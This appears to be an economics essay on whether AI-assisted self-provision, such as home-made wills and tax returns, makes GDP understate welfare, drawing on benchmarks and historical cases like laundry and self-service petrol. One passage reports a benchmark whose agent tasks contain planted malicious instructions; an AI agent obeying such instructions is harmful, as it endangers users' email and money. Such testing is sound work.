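If households bought less from lawyers and accountants, GDP would fall, even if people made as many wills and filed as many tax returns as before. The economy could look weaker while people were getting more from it. Khanna reports in *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026) that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. This matters more for reading the figures as more work moves into the home.

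### Work that crosses the production boundary

Coyle made this argument before ChatGPT existed, in *Do-it-yourself digital*, about people who book their own holidays, compare mortgages and manage their bank accounts online. They do work that travel agents, brokers and bank clerks used to do for wages. If households take over the work in which productivity is growing fastest, measured productivity growth slows even though nobody has become less productive. Suppose the staff of a bank branch spend half their time on transfers, where productivity grows by 4 per cent a year, and half on mortgage advice, where it doesn't grow. The branch's productivity rises by about 2 per cent a year. Once customers make their own transfers, the branch gives only advice, and its productivity growth drops to zero.

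The production boundary once had the opposite effect. Kuznets observed in 1947 that a large part of America's recorded growth came from businesses taking over work that families had done. In *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, Coyle adds that GDP and productivity growth in Britain and the United States rose in the 1970s and 1980s partly because more married women took paid jobs. If this shift made the figures exaggerate progress, they should understate it as households take work back.

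Coyle uses British banking to give a rough idea of the scale. The number of bank branches fell by 34 per cent from 2003, and the share of adults banking online rose from 30 to 63 per cent between 2007 and 2017. Productivity in the finance sector fell by about 18 per cent from 2008. But the financial crisis alone could explain that fall, and much of the clerks' work went to the banks' computers rather than to customers, who do little more to make a transfer on a phone than they did when they filled in a slip and queued.

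Coyle also ran a simple growth model in which households choose between bought and home-made services. The result depends heavily on how readily people switch between the two, which Ngai and Pissarides call *σ*. Raising *σ* from about 1.8 to 2.5 lowers market output from 90 to 72 per cent of its 2000–07 average. Coyle offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that it happened. Coyle concedes that nobody can tell how much work has moved from the market to the home without data on the time people spend on such tasks.

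By 2024 Coyle had extended the argument to AI, writing in *Why Digital Technologies Make Life More Complicated* that any full assessment of its costs and benefits must include people's unpaid time. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) goes further, suggesting that measured output could fall while people become better off. For example, if an accurate chatbot told patients which symptoms need a doctor, they might pay for fewer appointments and be just as healthy. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change. Ordinary technical progress lets a firm make the same product with fewer inputs, whereas output-saving change lets a person get the same result with fewer purchases. Household spending on the chatbot that replaces those purchases may be small. In May 2025 about 15.5 million people subscribed to ChatGPT's standard paid version, out of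 an estimated 400 million weekly users.

The argument assumes that what people make themselves is as good as the paid service. If home-made wills contain more mistakes than solicitors' wills, some of the recorded fall in output is a real loss. Coyle and Poquiz also allow that the divergence may be temporary, since total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts. They describe it as a known limitation of GDP as a guide to welfare, which is a milder criticism than saying GDP is wrong.

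### "Dark output"

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put forward a broader and bolder version of this view in May 2026. Its *AI Dark Output* defines the title phrase as value created with AI that official statistics miss or badly distort. This value consists of substituted work, which people were previously paid to do, and new work, which nobody would have paid a person to do. For example, when the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, researchers can run one before every project. SemiAnalysis expects new work to become by far the larger part. The distinction resembles the one between replacing and additional self-provision, but most of the firm's examples concern businesses.

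SemiAnalysis describes four ways in which output can go missing:

- **Boundary shift:** a firm or household starts doing for itself what it used to buy, and the transaction disappears.
- **Price collapse:** a service becomes so cheap that statisticians mistake the drop in spending for a drop in quantity.
- **Sector misrouting:** AI creates value in one industry, such as a hospital that processes its paperwork faster, but the only visible transaction is the software company's sale.
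- **New work invisibility:** someone uses AI for a task they would never have paid for, and the only record is the small charge for the AI.

Price collapse is a particular problem in services. Legal work, for example, has no natural unit, so statisticians estimate its quantity by dividing spending by a price index. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and AI can now produce one for about 50 cents. Suppose spending on lawyers falls from $100 million to $60 million as clients make their own simple wills. The lawyers keep the harder cases, and the index of their fees rises by 5 per cent. The estimated quantity of legal services then falls by 43 per cent, even if people have as many wills as before.

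When a company uses AI to do work it used to buy from another firm, the problem for GDP statistics is smaller than SemiAnalysis suggests. In one SemiAnalysis example, a company replaces a $10,000 human-resources service with $10 of AI, which is said to lower GDP by $9,990. But the service was an intermediate cost, like the lawyer's fee for the shop's lease, so the saving raises the company's own value added unless the company lowers its prices.

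SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over. The firm describes it as "exposed labor, not missing output". To choose the tasks, it ranked types of evidence, with test results lowest and companies' claims about what their products can do next. It counted a task only if businesses said they were already using AI for it in production. The firm had found no examples of the two highest-ranked types, which were a company successfully defending AI work in court and an insurer covering the risk of mistakes. Most of its evidence showed AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

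The estimate also leaves out households. It uses official data on wages and paid employment, and SemiAnalysis explains in an appendix that no comparable data exist on how households use AI. The $1.5 trillion figure therefore doesn't measure self-provision.

Hidden output and absent output also look the same in GDP. SemiAnalysis worries that critics will dismiss AI as a bubble if its costs are visible and its benefits are not. But the same reasoning could excuse any amount of unproductive spending, and the firm sells its analysis of AI's economics to subscribers. It proposes one indirect sign of dark output, falling employment combined with rising average wages in the industries most exposed to AI. Average wages can rise when low-paid junior staff lose their jobs, even if nobody gets a raise. However, any downturn in which firms dismiss junior staff first would produce the same pattern.

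### The search for missing output after 2004

Economists had a similar argument about smartphones and free online services. American labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, while these products were spreading. Some economists suspected that the growth had continued but was missing from the statistics.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown entirely. Economy-wide productivity growth slowed by about 0.324 percentage points a quarter, which compounds over 43 quarters to 15 per cent of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year. Unrecorded benefits that had not existed in 2004 would therefore have to be worth $8,400 a year per American. The largest published estimate of the internet's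 value to its users was less than a third of the $2.7 trillion.

Syverson then looked for other traces of the missing output. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no worse where digital technology made up a larger share of production or consumption. If the missing output had come from the American industries that make and service this technology, their true productivity would have had to rise by 363 per cent in 11 years. Syverson also compared GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up what everyone earns from production and should give the same total. If firms were paying workers to make products and then giving those products away, income would exceed output. Income did exceed output, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year after 2004, but the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from high profits, while labour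 income had fallen. Syverson regards none of these findings as decisive alone.

*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) argues that statisticians had always missed some improvements, so measurement error could explain a slowdown only if it had grown. Byrne and his co-authors corrected the official figures for computers, software, internet access and several other items, which made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse. Computer prices had been a bigger source of error before 2004, when more of the equipment was made in America. About two-thirds of industries had slowed, including retailing and much of manufacturing, where output is comparatively easy to measure.

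Byrne and colleagues note that tax software had reduced people's reliance on paid preparers, which made people better off in a way that GDP did not record. They point out that such self-provision was not new, since by the middle of the twentieth century households had taken over many tasks that paid servants did at its start. They conclude that these gains are "best treated as a separate concept from productivity change".

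### Why AI could be different

These studies are strong evidence that earlier digital technology did not cause the statistics to miss trillions of dollars of output. They are weaker evidence about self-provision, because two of Syverson's tests look for products that firms make and give away. When a household writes its own will, the solicitor's income falls along with the solicitor's output, so this creates no gap between national income and GDP. The will also wouldn't appear in the technology industry's output, because the household did much of the work. The breadth of the slowdown is more relevant. Manufacturing slowed too, and self-provision can't explain that because customers had not taken over the work of factories.

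AI can also replace more expensive services than travel websites did. Even so, households would have to take over a great deal of paid work to change the growth figures much. If they stopped buying services worth 1 per cent of GDP over five years and spent none of the savings, growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year lower, compared with a slowdown of about 1.5 points a year after 2004. The effect would be smaller if they spent most of the savings on other things, as seems likely.

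American productivity growth has recently picked up, probably for reasons that predate generative AI, so there is not yet a new slowdown to explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small. Productivity growth might have picked up more if GDP covered what people now do for themselves, but nobody has the data to show it.

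### An error in GDP or a reason for a second measure

Some complaints that GDP misses AI concern output that GDP is meant to count. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argues that American GDP leaves out most of the chip designer Nvidia's value added because the company outsources its manufacturing. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put American AI production at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimate that it was growing by more than 2,000 per cent a year after adjusting for quality. The blog Conversable Economist points out that AI's value to users did not necessarily grow as fast, since extra speed and power may be worth less and less to them. Both problems concern things that companies sell, so correcting them would not add to GDP what people make for themselves, such as a home-made will.

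GDP deliberately excludes the home-made will. In *Measuring GDP in a Digitalised Economy*, the OECD statisticians Ahmad and Schreyer (2016) considered whether GDP should include the work people do when they book their own flights or scan their own shopping. They concluded that it should not, because consistency would then require including cooking, decorating and assembling furniture. That would raise the old objections that such work has no market price and that its estimated value would swamp the market figures. They add that customers had always done some of the work, such as studying a travel agent's proposals or queuing at the bank, and that digital services may even have reduced the time it took. They found the framework broadly adequate for the digital economy, but thought prices and quality remained difficult to measure.

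Coyle replies that GDP stops being a simple record of market transactions once statisticians adjust it for inflation. A price index is meant to compare the cost of the same standard of living at different times, so real GDP already involves judgements about welfare. This is a good reason to measure the quality of purchased services more carefully, but it doesn't settle which activities GDP should cover. For example, statisticians can judge how much better a haircut has become without putting a value on shaving at home.

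The hardest cases are those where it is unclear who did the work. If a customer spends an evening drafting a will with a chatbot's help, the household has produced it, and GDP leaves it out by design. But if an AI agent asks five questions and delivers a finished will for 50 cents, the customer has arguably bought a will from a much cheaper supplier. An ideal price index would then show that wills had become cheaper, and real GDP need not fall. Ahmad and Schreyer already counted switches to cheaper online suppliers among the most difficult problems in measuring prices. As AI does more of the drafting, more of what now looks like self-provision could become a price measurement problem, which would be an error in GDP rather than a deliberate exclusion.

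Where households really do the work themselves, the case for a second measure is stronger than the case for changing GDP. A solicitor who loses clients has less income and pays less tax, and a GDP figure that included home-made wills would obscure this. But as Coyle points out, almost everyone in policy debates treats GDP as a measure of welfare, so a second measure would help only if people looked at it. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to develop separate accounts for AI, and the UK's Office for National Statistics is compiling one, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. An account of what AI companies produce would still leave out the time customers spend drafting, which belongs in a household satellite account.

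Tax returns are one way to check whether output has continued, because the tax authority receives them whoever prepares them. If paid preparers lost sales while people filed as many returns as before, just as accurately, the work would have continued outside GDP. But if the returns contained more mistakes, part of the recorded fall in output would be real.

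## Does AI cut the cost of doing it yourself by more than the cost of buying it?

How much output could no longer be counted in GDP depends on how many people find it cheaper to do the work themselves. AI lowers the customer's costs, but it can also lower the professional's, so access to a free chatbot doesn't necessarily make doing the work yourself cheaper than hiring someone. Frey's comparison of the fee with the customer's time leaves out the hours clients spend dealing with a professional and the risk of getting the job wrong.

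### The break-even value of time

Buying a service costs the fee, *p*, plus the *s* hours that the customer spends finding a provider, explaining the job and signing papers. Doing it oneself costs *m* for materials and tools, plus *h* hours of work. It also brings an expected loss from mistakes, *e*, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost, over and above the mistakes a professional would make. If an hour is worth *w* to the customer, doing the job oneself is cheaper when

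*m* + *e* + *wh* < *p* + *ws*

The job usually takes the customer longer than dealing with a provider would, so *h* is greater than *s*. Putting the hours on one side and dividing by the difference gives the break-even value of time:

(*p* − *m* − *e*)/(*h* − *s*)

People whose hour is worth less than this do the job themselves, and everyone else buys it.

Suppose an accountant charges $400 for a complicated tax return and takes an hour of the client's time. Without AI, a client who prepared the return alone would need $50 of software and eight hours, and would run a 5 per cent risk of a mistake costing $2,000, an expected loss of $100. Preparing it alone would save $250 on average but take seven more hours, so the client would break even if an hour of their time were worth about $36.

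AI then cuts the client's materials to $20, the time to two hours and the risk to 3 per cent. The accountant also uses AI and lowers the fee to $250. Preparing the return alone now saves $170 but takes one extra hour, a worthwhile trade for nearly everyone. But if competition pushes the fee down to $100, preparing it alone saves only $20, and people whose hour is worth between $20 and $36 stop preparing their own returns and hire the accountant.

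| | Fee (*p*) | Materials (*m*) | Expected loss (*e*) | Own hours (*h*) | Hours with provider (*s*) | Break-even value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $400 | $50 | $100 | 8 | 1 | $36 |
| With AI, smaller fee cut | $250 | $20 | $60 | 2 | 1 | $170 |
| With AI, larger fee cut | $100 | $20 | $60 | 2 | 1 | $20 |

For a client whose time is worth $30 an hour, AI reduces the full cost of preparing their own return by $250, from $390 to $140. The full cost of hiring the accountant falls by $150 with the smaller fee cut and by $300 with the larger one.

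AI can also make it less harmful for people to neglect the value of their time, as Frey thinks they do. Before AI, someone whose hour is worth $60 but who counts it as $30 would have prepared the return alone and been $170 worse off than with the accountant. With AI, the same person chooses correctly at either fee, preparing the return if the accountant charges $250 and hiring the accountant if the fee is $100.

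### How far the fee can fall

Given the client's new costs, the break-even value stays at $36 only if the fee falls to about $116. The accountant therefore has to cut the fee by 71 per cent to keep the same share of clients. Hiring the accountant now saves the client one hour of work instead of seven.

Whether the accountant can charge that little depends on what the fee covers. Suppose the original $400 covered five hours of work at $60 an hour, plus $100 for rent, insurance and advertising. If AI halves the hours, the fee can fall to $250. If the accountant needs only one hour, the fee can fall to $160, but the break-even value is then $80, which is still higher than before AI, so more people prepare their own returns. To charge $100, the accountant would have to work for nothing or cut overheads.

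An online firm with thousands of clients and no local offices might manage the larger fee cut. Such a cut is therefore most likely for standard jobs, where a firm can spread its overheads over many clients and rivals force it to pass on its savings. It is less likely where each client needs a long conversation or where licensing keeps new firms out.

Free chatbots may also hold fees down. Coyle thinks new legal technology companies could end up competing with free chatbots or agents rather than with expensive law firms. In the tax example, a client whose hour is worth $30 would pay such a company at most $110, because above that, using the chatbot would be cheaper. A company that could not cover its costs at that price would have to find busier clients or clients with harder returns.

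### Taxes, practice and enjoyment

Tax systems favour self-provision, because governments tax a solicitor's work but not a household's. Suppose a customer and a solicitor both earn £30 an hour and pay 30 per cent tax on extra earnings, and the solicitor's fee carries value added tax (VAT) at 20 per cent. Even if the solicitor had no overheads, an hour of the solicitor's time would cost the customer £36. The customer takes home £21 an hour, so paying for it takes about an hour and 43 minutes of work. For two people on the same hourly pay, the general formula is

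(1 + *v*)/(1 − *t*)

where *v* is the VAT rate and *t* is the tax rate on the customer's extra earnings. Here it comes to 1.7, so hiring the solicitor is worthwhile only if the solicitor works at least 1.7 times as fast as the customer.

Solicitors used to pass that test easily for difficult legal work. A solicitor who needs two hours for a job that would take the customer ten is five times as fast. If AI cuts the solicitor's time to an hour and the customer's to an hour and a half, the fee is £36 but the customer's time is worth only £31.50. Because of tax, the customer would then do the job even though the solicitor is still faster. This effect is weaker for people on fixed salaries, who can't turn a spare hour into extra pay and may value it at more or less than their wage.

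By supplying the knowledge, a chatbot saves the most learning time on jobs people rarely do. Someone who files a tax return every year can spread the time spent learning how over many returns, but most people make only a few wills in their lives. People do use AI for work outside their training. OpenAI's *From Capability to Utility* reports that 43.5 per cent of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to a different occupation. But a count of messages doesn't measure how well people did those tasks, and someone without training is less able to spot the chatbot's mistakes.

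If only a licence holder can finish a job, the break-even formula applies to the parts that don't require a licence, such as working out whether a rash needs a doctor.

One can account for enjoyment by adding what a person would give up for the pleasure of doing the job to the money saved, or by subtracting what they would pay to avoid it. If the accountant charges $250, a client who would pay $100 to avoid tax forms has a break-even value of $70 instead of $170. However, in *LifeVal*, a paper from OpenAI, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how much they would spend on a perfect digital assistant, and found that whether people liked or disliked an activity did not consistently predict how much they would pay for help with it.

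### A £12,000 estate

Coyle's example of a £12,000 lawyer's bill for probate gives a realistic price for the formula. Probate is the legal confirmation that someone may deal with a dead person's property. Coyle gives no hours, so suppose an executor would spend 10 hours dealing with the lawyer, or 100 hours doing everything without one. If the executor's time is worth £20 an hour, the extra 90 hours are worth £1,800. Even without AI, doing the work oneself is then cheaper unless the expected loss from mistakes is more than £10,200.

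If AI cut the 100 hours to 30, it would save the executor time worth another £1,400, or about 12 per cent of the fee. Saving time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason families pay so much. Executors can be personally liable if they distribute an estate wrongly, and many people don't know where to start or can't face the paperwork while grieving. AI would lead more families to do the work themselves mostly by making mistakes less likely, or by making executors more confident.

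The executor's hours matter much more when other heirs share the saving. The lawyer's fee normally comes out of the estate, so an executor who is one of four equal heirs pays only £3,000 of it but would do all the work. Without AI, an expected loss of £1,200 from mistakes would be enough to make that executor hire the lawyer, assuming the executor alone paid for them. With AI, it would take an expected loss of £2,600.

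### What a mistake costs

Tax returns give some of the clearest evidence on mistakes, because each return has a right answer and the law sets penalties for many errors. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on 100 invented American tax cases and calculated what their errors would cost. If a model overstated the tax, the cost was the overpayment. If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 per cent of the bill, whichever was larger, the cost was a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall. If it declined to answer, the cost was $270, because the US tax authority says the average American spends $270 and 13 hours on filing. Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, the average cost per case is the least a company could charge for the service if it compensated customers for its mistakes.

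A model that got more answers right did not always have a lower average cost. OpenAI's o3 answered 56 cases correctly and GPT-4.1 only 48, but the average cost was $6,432 for o3 and $533 for GPT-4.1, because a few of o3's errors were extremely expensive. GPT-5 got 76 right at an average cost of $299, with a wide margin of error. A company would have done about as well by sending every customer to a professional for $270 as by using GPT-5.

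The cost fell sharply when models could decline to answer. DeepSeek-R1 cost $304 per case when it answered every case, but $94 when it worked through each case twice and declined if its two answers differed. A taxpayer could copy this by asking a chatbot the same question in two separate conversations and going to an accountant if the answers differ. When o3 translated the rules into a program and declined if the program failed to run, it cost $47 per case. These figures are probably too low for a real household, because Jurayj and colleagues assign no cost to smaller understatements of tax or to time spent dealing with the tax authority afterwards.

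Models have become much better at tax since then. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (2025) reported that the best models calculated fewer than a third of its American federal returns correctly. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's 51 cases. GPT-6 got 38 per cent of returns exactly right unaided and 66 per cent with web search. When it turned the official forms and instructions into a program, it got 95 per cent right at the first attempt and 100 per cent after debugging. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40 per cent right unaided, 64 per cent with web search and 95 per cent with a debugged program.

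Few households would build such a program, but a company would need to build it only once a year for all its customers. Whether the program leads more people to do their own taxes depends on who uses it. In a free chatbot, it would reduce the customer's expected losses, but an accountant could also use it to cut fees. The tests also supply all the necessary information about each taxpayer, so they measure whether a model can do the sums. Someone who forgets to mention a deductible expense could still pay too much.

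### Tests on household tasks

Finding child care or planning a repair has no single right answer, so researchers score these tasks against lists of requirements. One such test, LifeVal, contains 169 tasks written by people who had done them several times in their own lives. According to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, the average score rose from 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 80.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 80.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A model can average 80 per cent by nearly finishing many tasks, so the score doesn't mean it completed four tasks in five. The forum adds that outsiders can't reproduce the scores.

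Yang and colleagues found that giving wrong information or a wrong recommendation was the type of failure that varied least between models. GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it could not find or verify something. Users can finish the job themselves after these failures, which adds to their hours. A wrong recommendation is more likely to go unnoticed and add to their losses.

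The models also did much worse without the background information that users had written out for them. They did about as badly when the same facts appeared somewhere in the user's past conversations. People who want a good result therefore still have to brief the AI and check its output. *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) cites a survey in which 6,000 digital workers reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting errors. The survey came from Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, and covered people at work. Households have fewer tasks, but they have to do the same briefing, checking and correcting with less training.

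*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps) passed only if it scored at least 85 per cent overall and did not do badly on any part. The best agents passed 55 per cent of the 77 tasks, and the pass rate across all agents was 32 per cent. The leading agents took seven or eight minutes per task. A cheaper one took three minutes, cost 10 cents per task and passed about a third of them. Running an agent costs very little compared with a professional's fee, so the customer's remaining burden is mostly checking the work and bearing the risk of mistakes.

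Most of the leading agents' mistakes were small. In 72 per cent of the cases where they lost marks on part of a task, they still scored four out of five. But some omissions could ruin a plan. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to holidaymakers, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property had to be legally eligible but did not look up whether local rules allowed such rentals. A good local lawyer would probably have raised this first. Frey makes the same complaint about chatbots and tax deductions.

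AI agents that handle email and money bring risks that someone filling in a printed form does not face. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, describes ShellBench, a test of 100 tasks such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Some of the tasks include planted malicious instructions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks. Across all models, 15.7 per cent of attempts failed at least one safety check.

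Clear repair instructions can be dangerous if they leave out safety warnings. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested models on 100 home repair and improvement tasks, and the best scored 55.8 per cent. The models nearly always gave step-by-step instructions, but even the best ones met only 58 per cent of the requirements for safety warnings and 51 per cent of those for recommending a professional. Better models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The pattern still matters because someone with easy instructions and no warning may attempt electrical work they would otherwise have left to an electrician. The instructions would reduce the hours they need for the job, but their expected losses would rise.

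LifeVal, EverydayBench and the AI Consumer Index score the AI's work without having a professional or an unaided customer attempt the same tasks, so they can't show whether AI raises or lowers a household's expected losses. An agent that fails 45 per cent of the time might still be a big improvement on guesswork. The losses from its failures also depend on the task, and can range from a few dollars wasted on a poor choice of rucksack to a house left to the wrong person by a badly worded will.

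### When an agent finishes the job

OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to take on many time-consuming life tasks "faster than you can". The agent's speed matters less than how little attention it needs, because the user can do something else while it works. The user still has to explain the job, find the documents, check the result and approve it. A solicitor's client does most of this too, so *h* falls towards *s*. The main difference is in the checking, because a client can rely to some extent on the solicitor's training and insurance, while someone who uses an agent has to read the will closely or accept the risk.

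As the gap closes, the value of the customer's time matters less to the choice. If the agent and the solicitor take up the same amount of that time, the agent is the better deal whenever its price plus the expected loss is less than the solicitor's fee, whether the customer's hour is worth $10 or $500. High earners who have always hired professionals could then stop doing so.

If the agent takes less of the customer's time than a professional does, high earners may even be the first to switch. Suppose an agent costs $80, including expected losses, and takes half an hour of the customer's time, while a professional charges $60 and takes an hour. The agent costs $20 more but saves half an hour, so people whose time is worth more than $40 an hour choose the agent, and lower earners hire the professional.

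A customer who receives a finished will from an AI agent has arguably bought it, just as a client who spends an hour answering a solicitor's questions has bought a will. Comparing *h* with *s* is a practical way to tell whether customers have bought a service or done the work themselves.

It also matters who pays for mistakes. The company that Jurayj and colleagues imagine would compensate customers for its errors, so its price would include the expected loss. It would be selling a finished tax return, much as an accountant does. A company that makes users bear all the losses is selling something closer to a tool, even if its agent completes the whole return.

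Frey's prediction that customers will end up with more unpaid work fits chatbots better than agents. The accountant loses the client either way. A client who uses a chatbot takes over part of the accountant's work, but one whose agent finishes the tax return may have no more to do than before.

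## What earlier technologies did to paid services

During the twentieth century, customers took over several kinds of paid work, from washing clothes to filling up cars and booking flights. Frey expects AI to continue this shift, reducing paid jobs and adding unpaid hours. But the earlier technologies had mixed effects on both, and comparing them helps to identify which services customers are most likely to take over with AI.

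### Laundry

Washing clothes around 1900 meant carrying water to the stove, heating it and scrubbing by hand. Econlib (2003) reports that 98 per cent of American households used a 12-cent scrubboard, and that only 24 per cent had running water in 1890. Many families paid to avoid the job. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, quoted in Rodale's *The hidden herstory of laundry*, describes laundresses as the most numerous of all specialised house servants. Women who did their own cooking, sewing and cleaning often still hired a laundress or sent some of the washing out to her home or a commercial laundry. Laundry work was the sixth most common job for American women in 1920, according to the Women's Bureau's *100 Years of Working Women*, and by 1940 it had dropped out of the top ten.

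Counts from the U.S. Census Bureau, in thousands of workers, show that families did not simply switch from laundresses to washing machines.

| Year | Laundresses in private households | Laundry and dry-cleaning workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 280 | 91 |
| 1910 | 513 | 132 |
| 1920 | 375 | 142 |
| 1930 | 344 | 265 |
| 1940 | 203 | 314 |
| 1950 | 76 | 462 |
| 1960 | 41 | 412 |

Laundresses first lost work to other paid workers. Between 1910 and 1930 their number fell by a third, while commercial laundries and dry-cleaners doubled their staff. Many of the women who lost this work were Black. *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States, puts the number of Black laundresses at 368,000 in 1910 and 271,000 in 1930. Black laundresses who moved north found few laundress jobs, probably because commercial laundries were already well established in the big northern cities.

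The electric washing machine then took business from the laundries. Commercial laundries peaked in the 1920s and could have taken the work out of the home entirely, according to Cowan's account as summarised in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013). The census count of laundry and dry-cleaning workers rose until 1950, but it includes dry-cleaners and workers at laundries that served hotels and hospitals, so families could have been sending out less washing long before the total fell. Relative to population, the number of paid laundry workers in the United States fell from about seven per 1,000 people in 1910 to about two and a half in 1960.

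In a trial supervised by American rural electrification officials in the mid-1940s, farm wives took about four hours to wash a load by hand and 41 minutes with an electric machine. Commercial laundries already had machines, so they had less to gain. Ngai and Pissarides usually assume that productivity grows faster in the market than at home, but in laundry it probably grew faster at home, and the work moved there, as their formula predicts.

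A washing machine saved more than three hours a load for a woman who had scrubbed clothes by hand, but added 41 minutes for a woman who had paid a laundress. Cowan (1985) argues in *More Work for Mother* that household machines mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, and that middle-class women also had to meet rising standards of cleanliness. They therefore spent as much time on housework as women had in colonial times.

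Estimates of hours broadly support Cowan for the period when most households acquired their appliances. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time diaries to modern surveys and found that women of prime working age did about six hours less unpaid work a week in 1965 than in 1900, a small change considering how much equipment they had gained. Their weekly hours fell by another 12 by 2005. Men's rose by 13 over the century, so much of the work moved from women to men. Averaged over the entire population, unpaid work increased slightly.

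### Did appliances send women out to work?

Jobs for laundresses disappeared, but the washing machine may have helped other women to take paid work. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) used Becker's idea of the household as a producer to model how a family decides whether to buy new appliances and whether the wife takes a job. As appliances become cheaper in the model, more families buy them and more wives take jobs. The share of married American women with paid jobs rose from about 5 per cent in 1900 to about half in 1980, and the model can account for much of that rise.

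This shows that appliances could have had such an effect, but other explanations fit the same trend. Greenwood and colleagues concede that the historical evidence is thin. Ramey's dates also fit their explanation poorly, because women's unpaid hours fell twice as much after 1965 as in the 65 years before it, although washing machines and refrigerators were already common by then. Women may have cut back on housework because they had taken jobs. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* describes another possibility, that changing social norms and new kinds of jobs brought women into paid work. A family with two incomes can also afford more appliances, so women's employment and appliance ownership would rise together even if appliances did not free women's time for paid work.

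*Assessing the 'Engines of Liberation'* (2008) compares countries and finds that lower appliance prices led more women to take paid work. To check that women's employment was not driving appliance prices, it used price differences that came from the prices of manufactured goods in general and from countries' terms of trade. Appliances probably contributed, but the size of their contribution is disputed. The women who benefited were mostly not those who had lost work as laundresses.

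### Supermarkets and self-checkouts

In older groceries, a clerk fetched and weighed what the customer asked for. In 1916 the American chain Piggly Wiggly opened the first self-service grocery, where shoppers collected the goods themselves. Gershuny's British figures show how much time people later spent shopping as shops grew bigger and further away.

Customers in self-service shops did much of the clerk's former work, but the shops still employed many people to take the money. The Women's Bureau counted about 678,000 American women working as cashiers in 1970 and just over 2 million in 2000. However, a cashier needed to know less about the goods than a clerk who advised customers and weighed out their orders.

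With self-checkouts, shoppers also do the cashier's job. About 2.4 million American women worked as cashiers in both 2010 and 2018, while the number of women in the labour force grew by 6 per cent. These totals don't isolate the effect of self-checkout, because they include restaurants and other businesses, and online shopping also reduced the need for cashiers. But they do show that cashiers' jobs didn't collapse during those years. Some shops have also removed their self-checkouts. In 2024 the discount chain Dollar General took them out of some 12,000 shops, largely because of stolen and wrongly scanned goods.

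### Petrol stations

Petrol stations provide better evidence because staff and customers do the same job, and some American states banned customers from doing it. Johnson and Romeo (2000) report in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* that 23 states barred self-service in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, and nearly 80 per cent of petrol sold nationally was self-service.

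Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used census returns from individual stations between 1977 and 1992 to estimate how many paid workers self-service replaced. The returns gave each station's staff, pumps and fuel sales, but didn't say which employees served fuel and which repaired cars or worked in the shop. Basker and her co-authors therefore estimated an equation of the form

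*E* = *L* + *aF* + *bS*

where *E* is the number of employees and *L* is the number the station needs regardless of how much fuel it sells. *F* and *S* are its full-service and self-service fuel sales, and *a* and *b* are the labour each unit of those sales requires. Their preferred version compares the same station in different years and allows for changes in each state, and for whether the station had a shop or repaired cars. Because many stations had rounded their fuel sales, they used the number of pumps of each type to correct for the error.

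The study found that self-service took about three-quarters as much attendants' labour as full service. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants for full service and three for self-service. The estimated saving ranged from about a sixth to a half of the attendants' labour, depending on the method. It was limited partly because most stations in the study still needed someone to take payment, as card readers on pumps were rare until the 1990s.

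Employment did not fall over the longer run. Petrol stations and convenience stores that sold petrol employed about 721,000 people in 1977 and 922,000 in 1997, even though the number of outlets fell. They stayed open longer and sold more food, drink and tobacco. Of the purely self-service stations in the study, 73 per cent had a convenience store and 4 per cent had a repair shop. Of the full-service stations, 22 per cent had a convenience store and 56 per cent had a repair shop. Johnson and Romeo found that the self-service bans in New Jersey and Oregon slowed the spread of convenience stores, which suggests that self-service helped cause the shift from repairs to retail.

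Attendants did much worse than the stations. The share of petrol station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from about 46 per cent in 1979 to 27 per cent in 1992. In New Jersey and Oregon, which banned self-service, it rose from 43 to 60 per cent, though the survey covered few workers there. Attendants could perhaps move to the till, but stations without repair shops had less work for mechanics. Some of the new jobs at stations may also have replaced jobs in other shops, because people who bought milk at a petrol station no longer bought it from a grocer.

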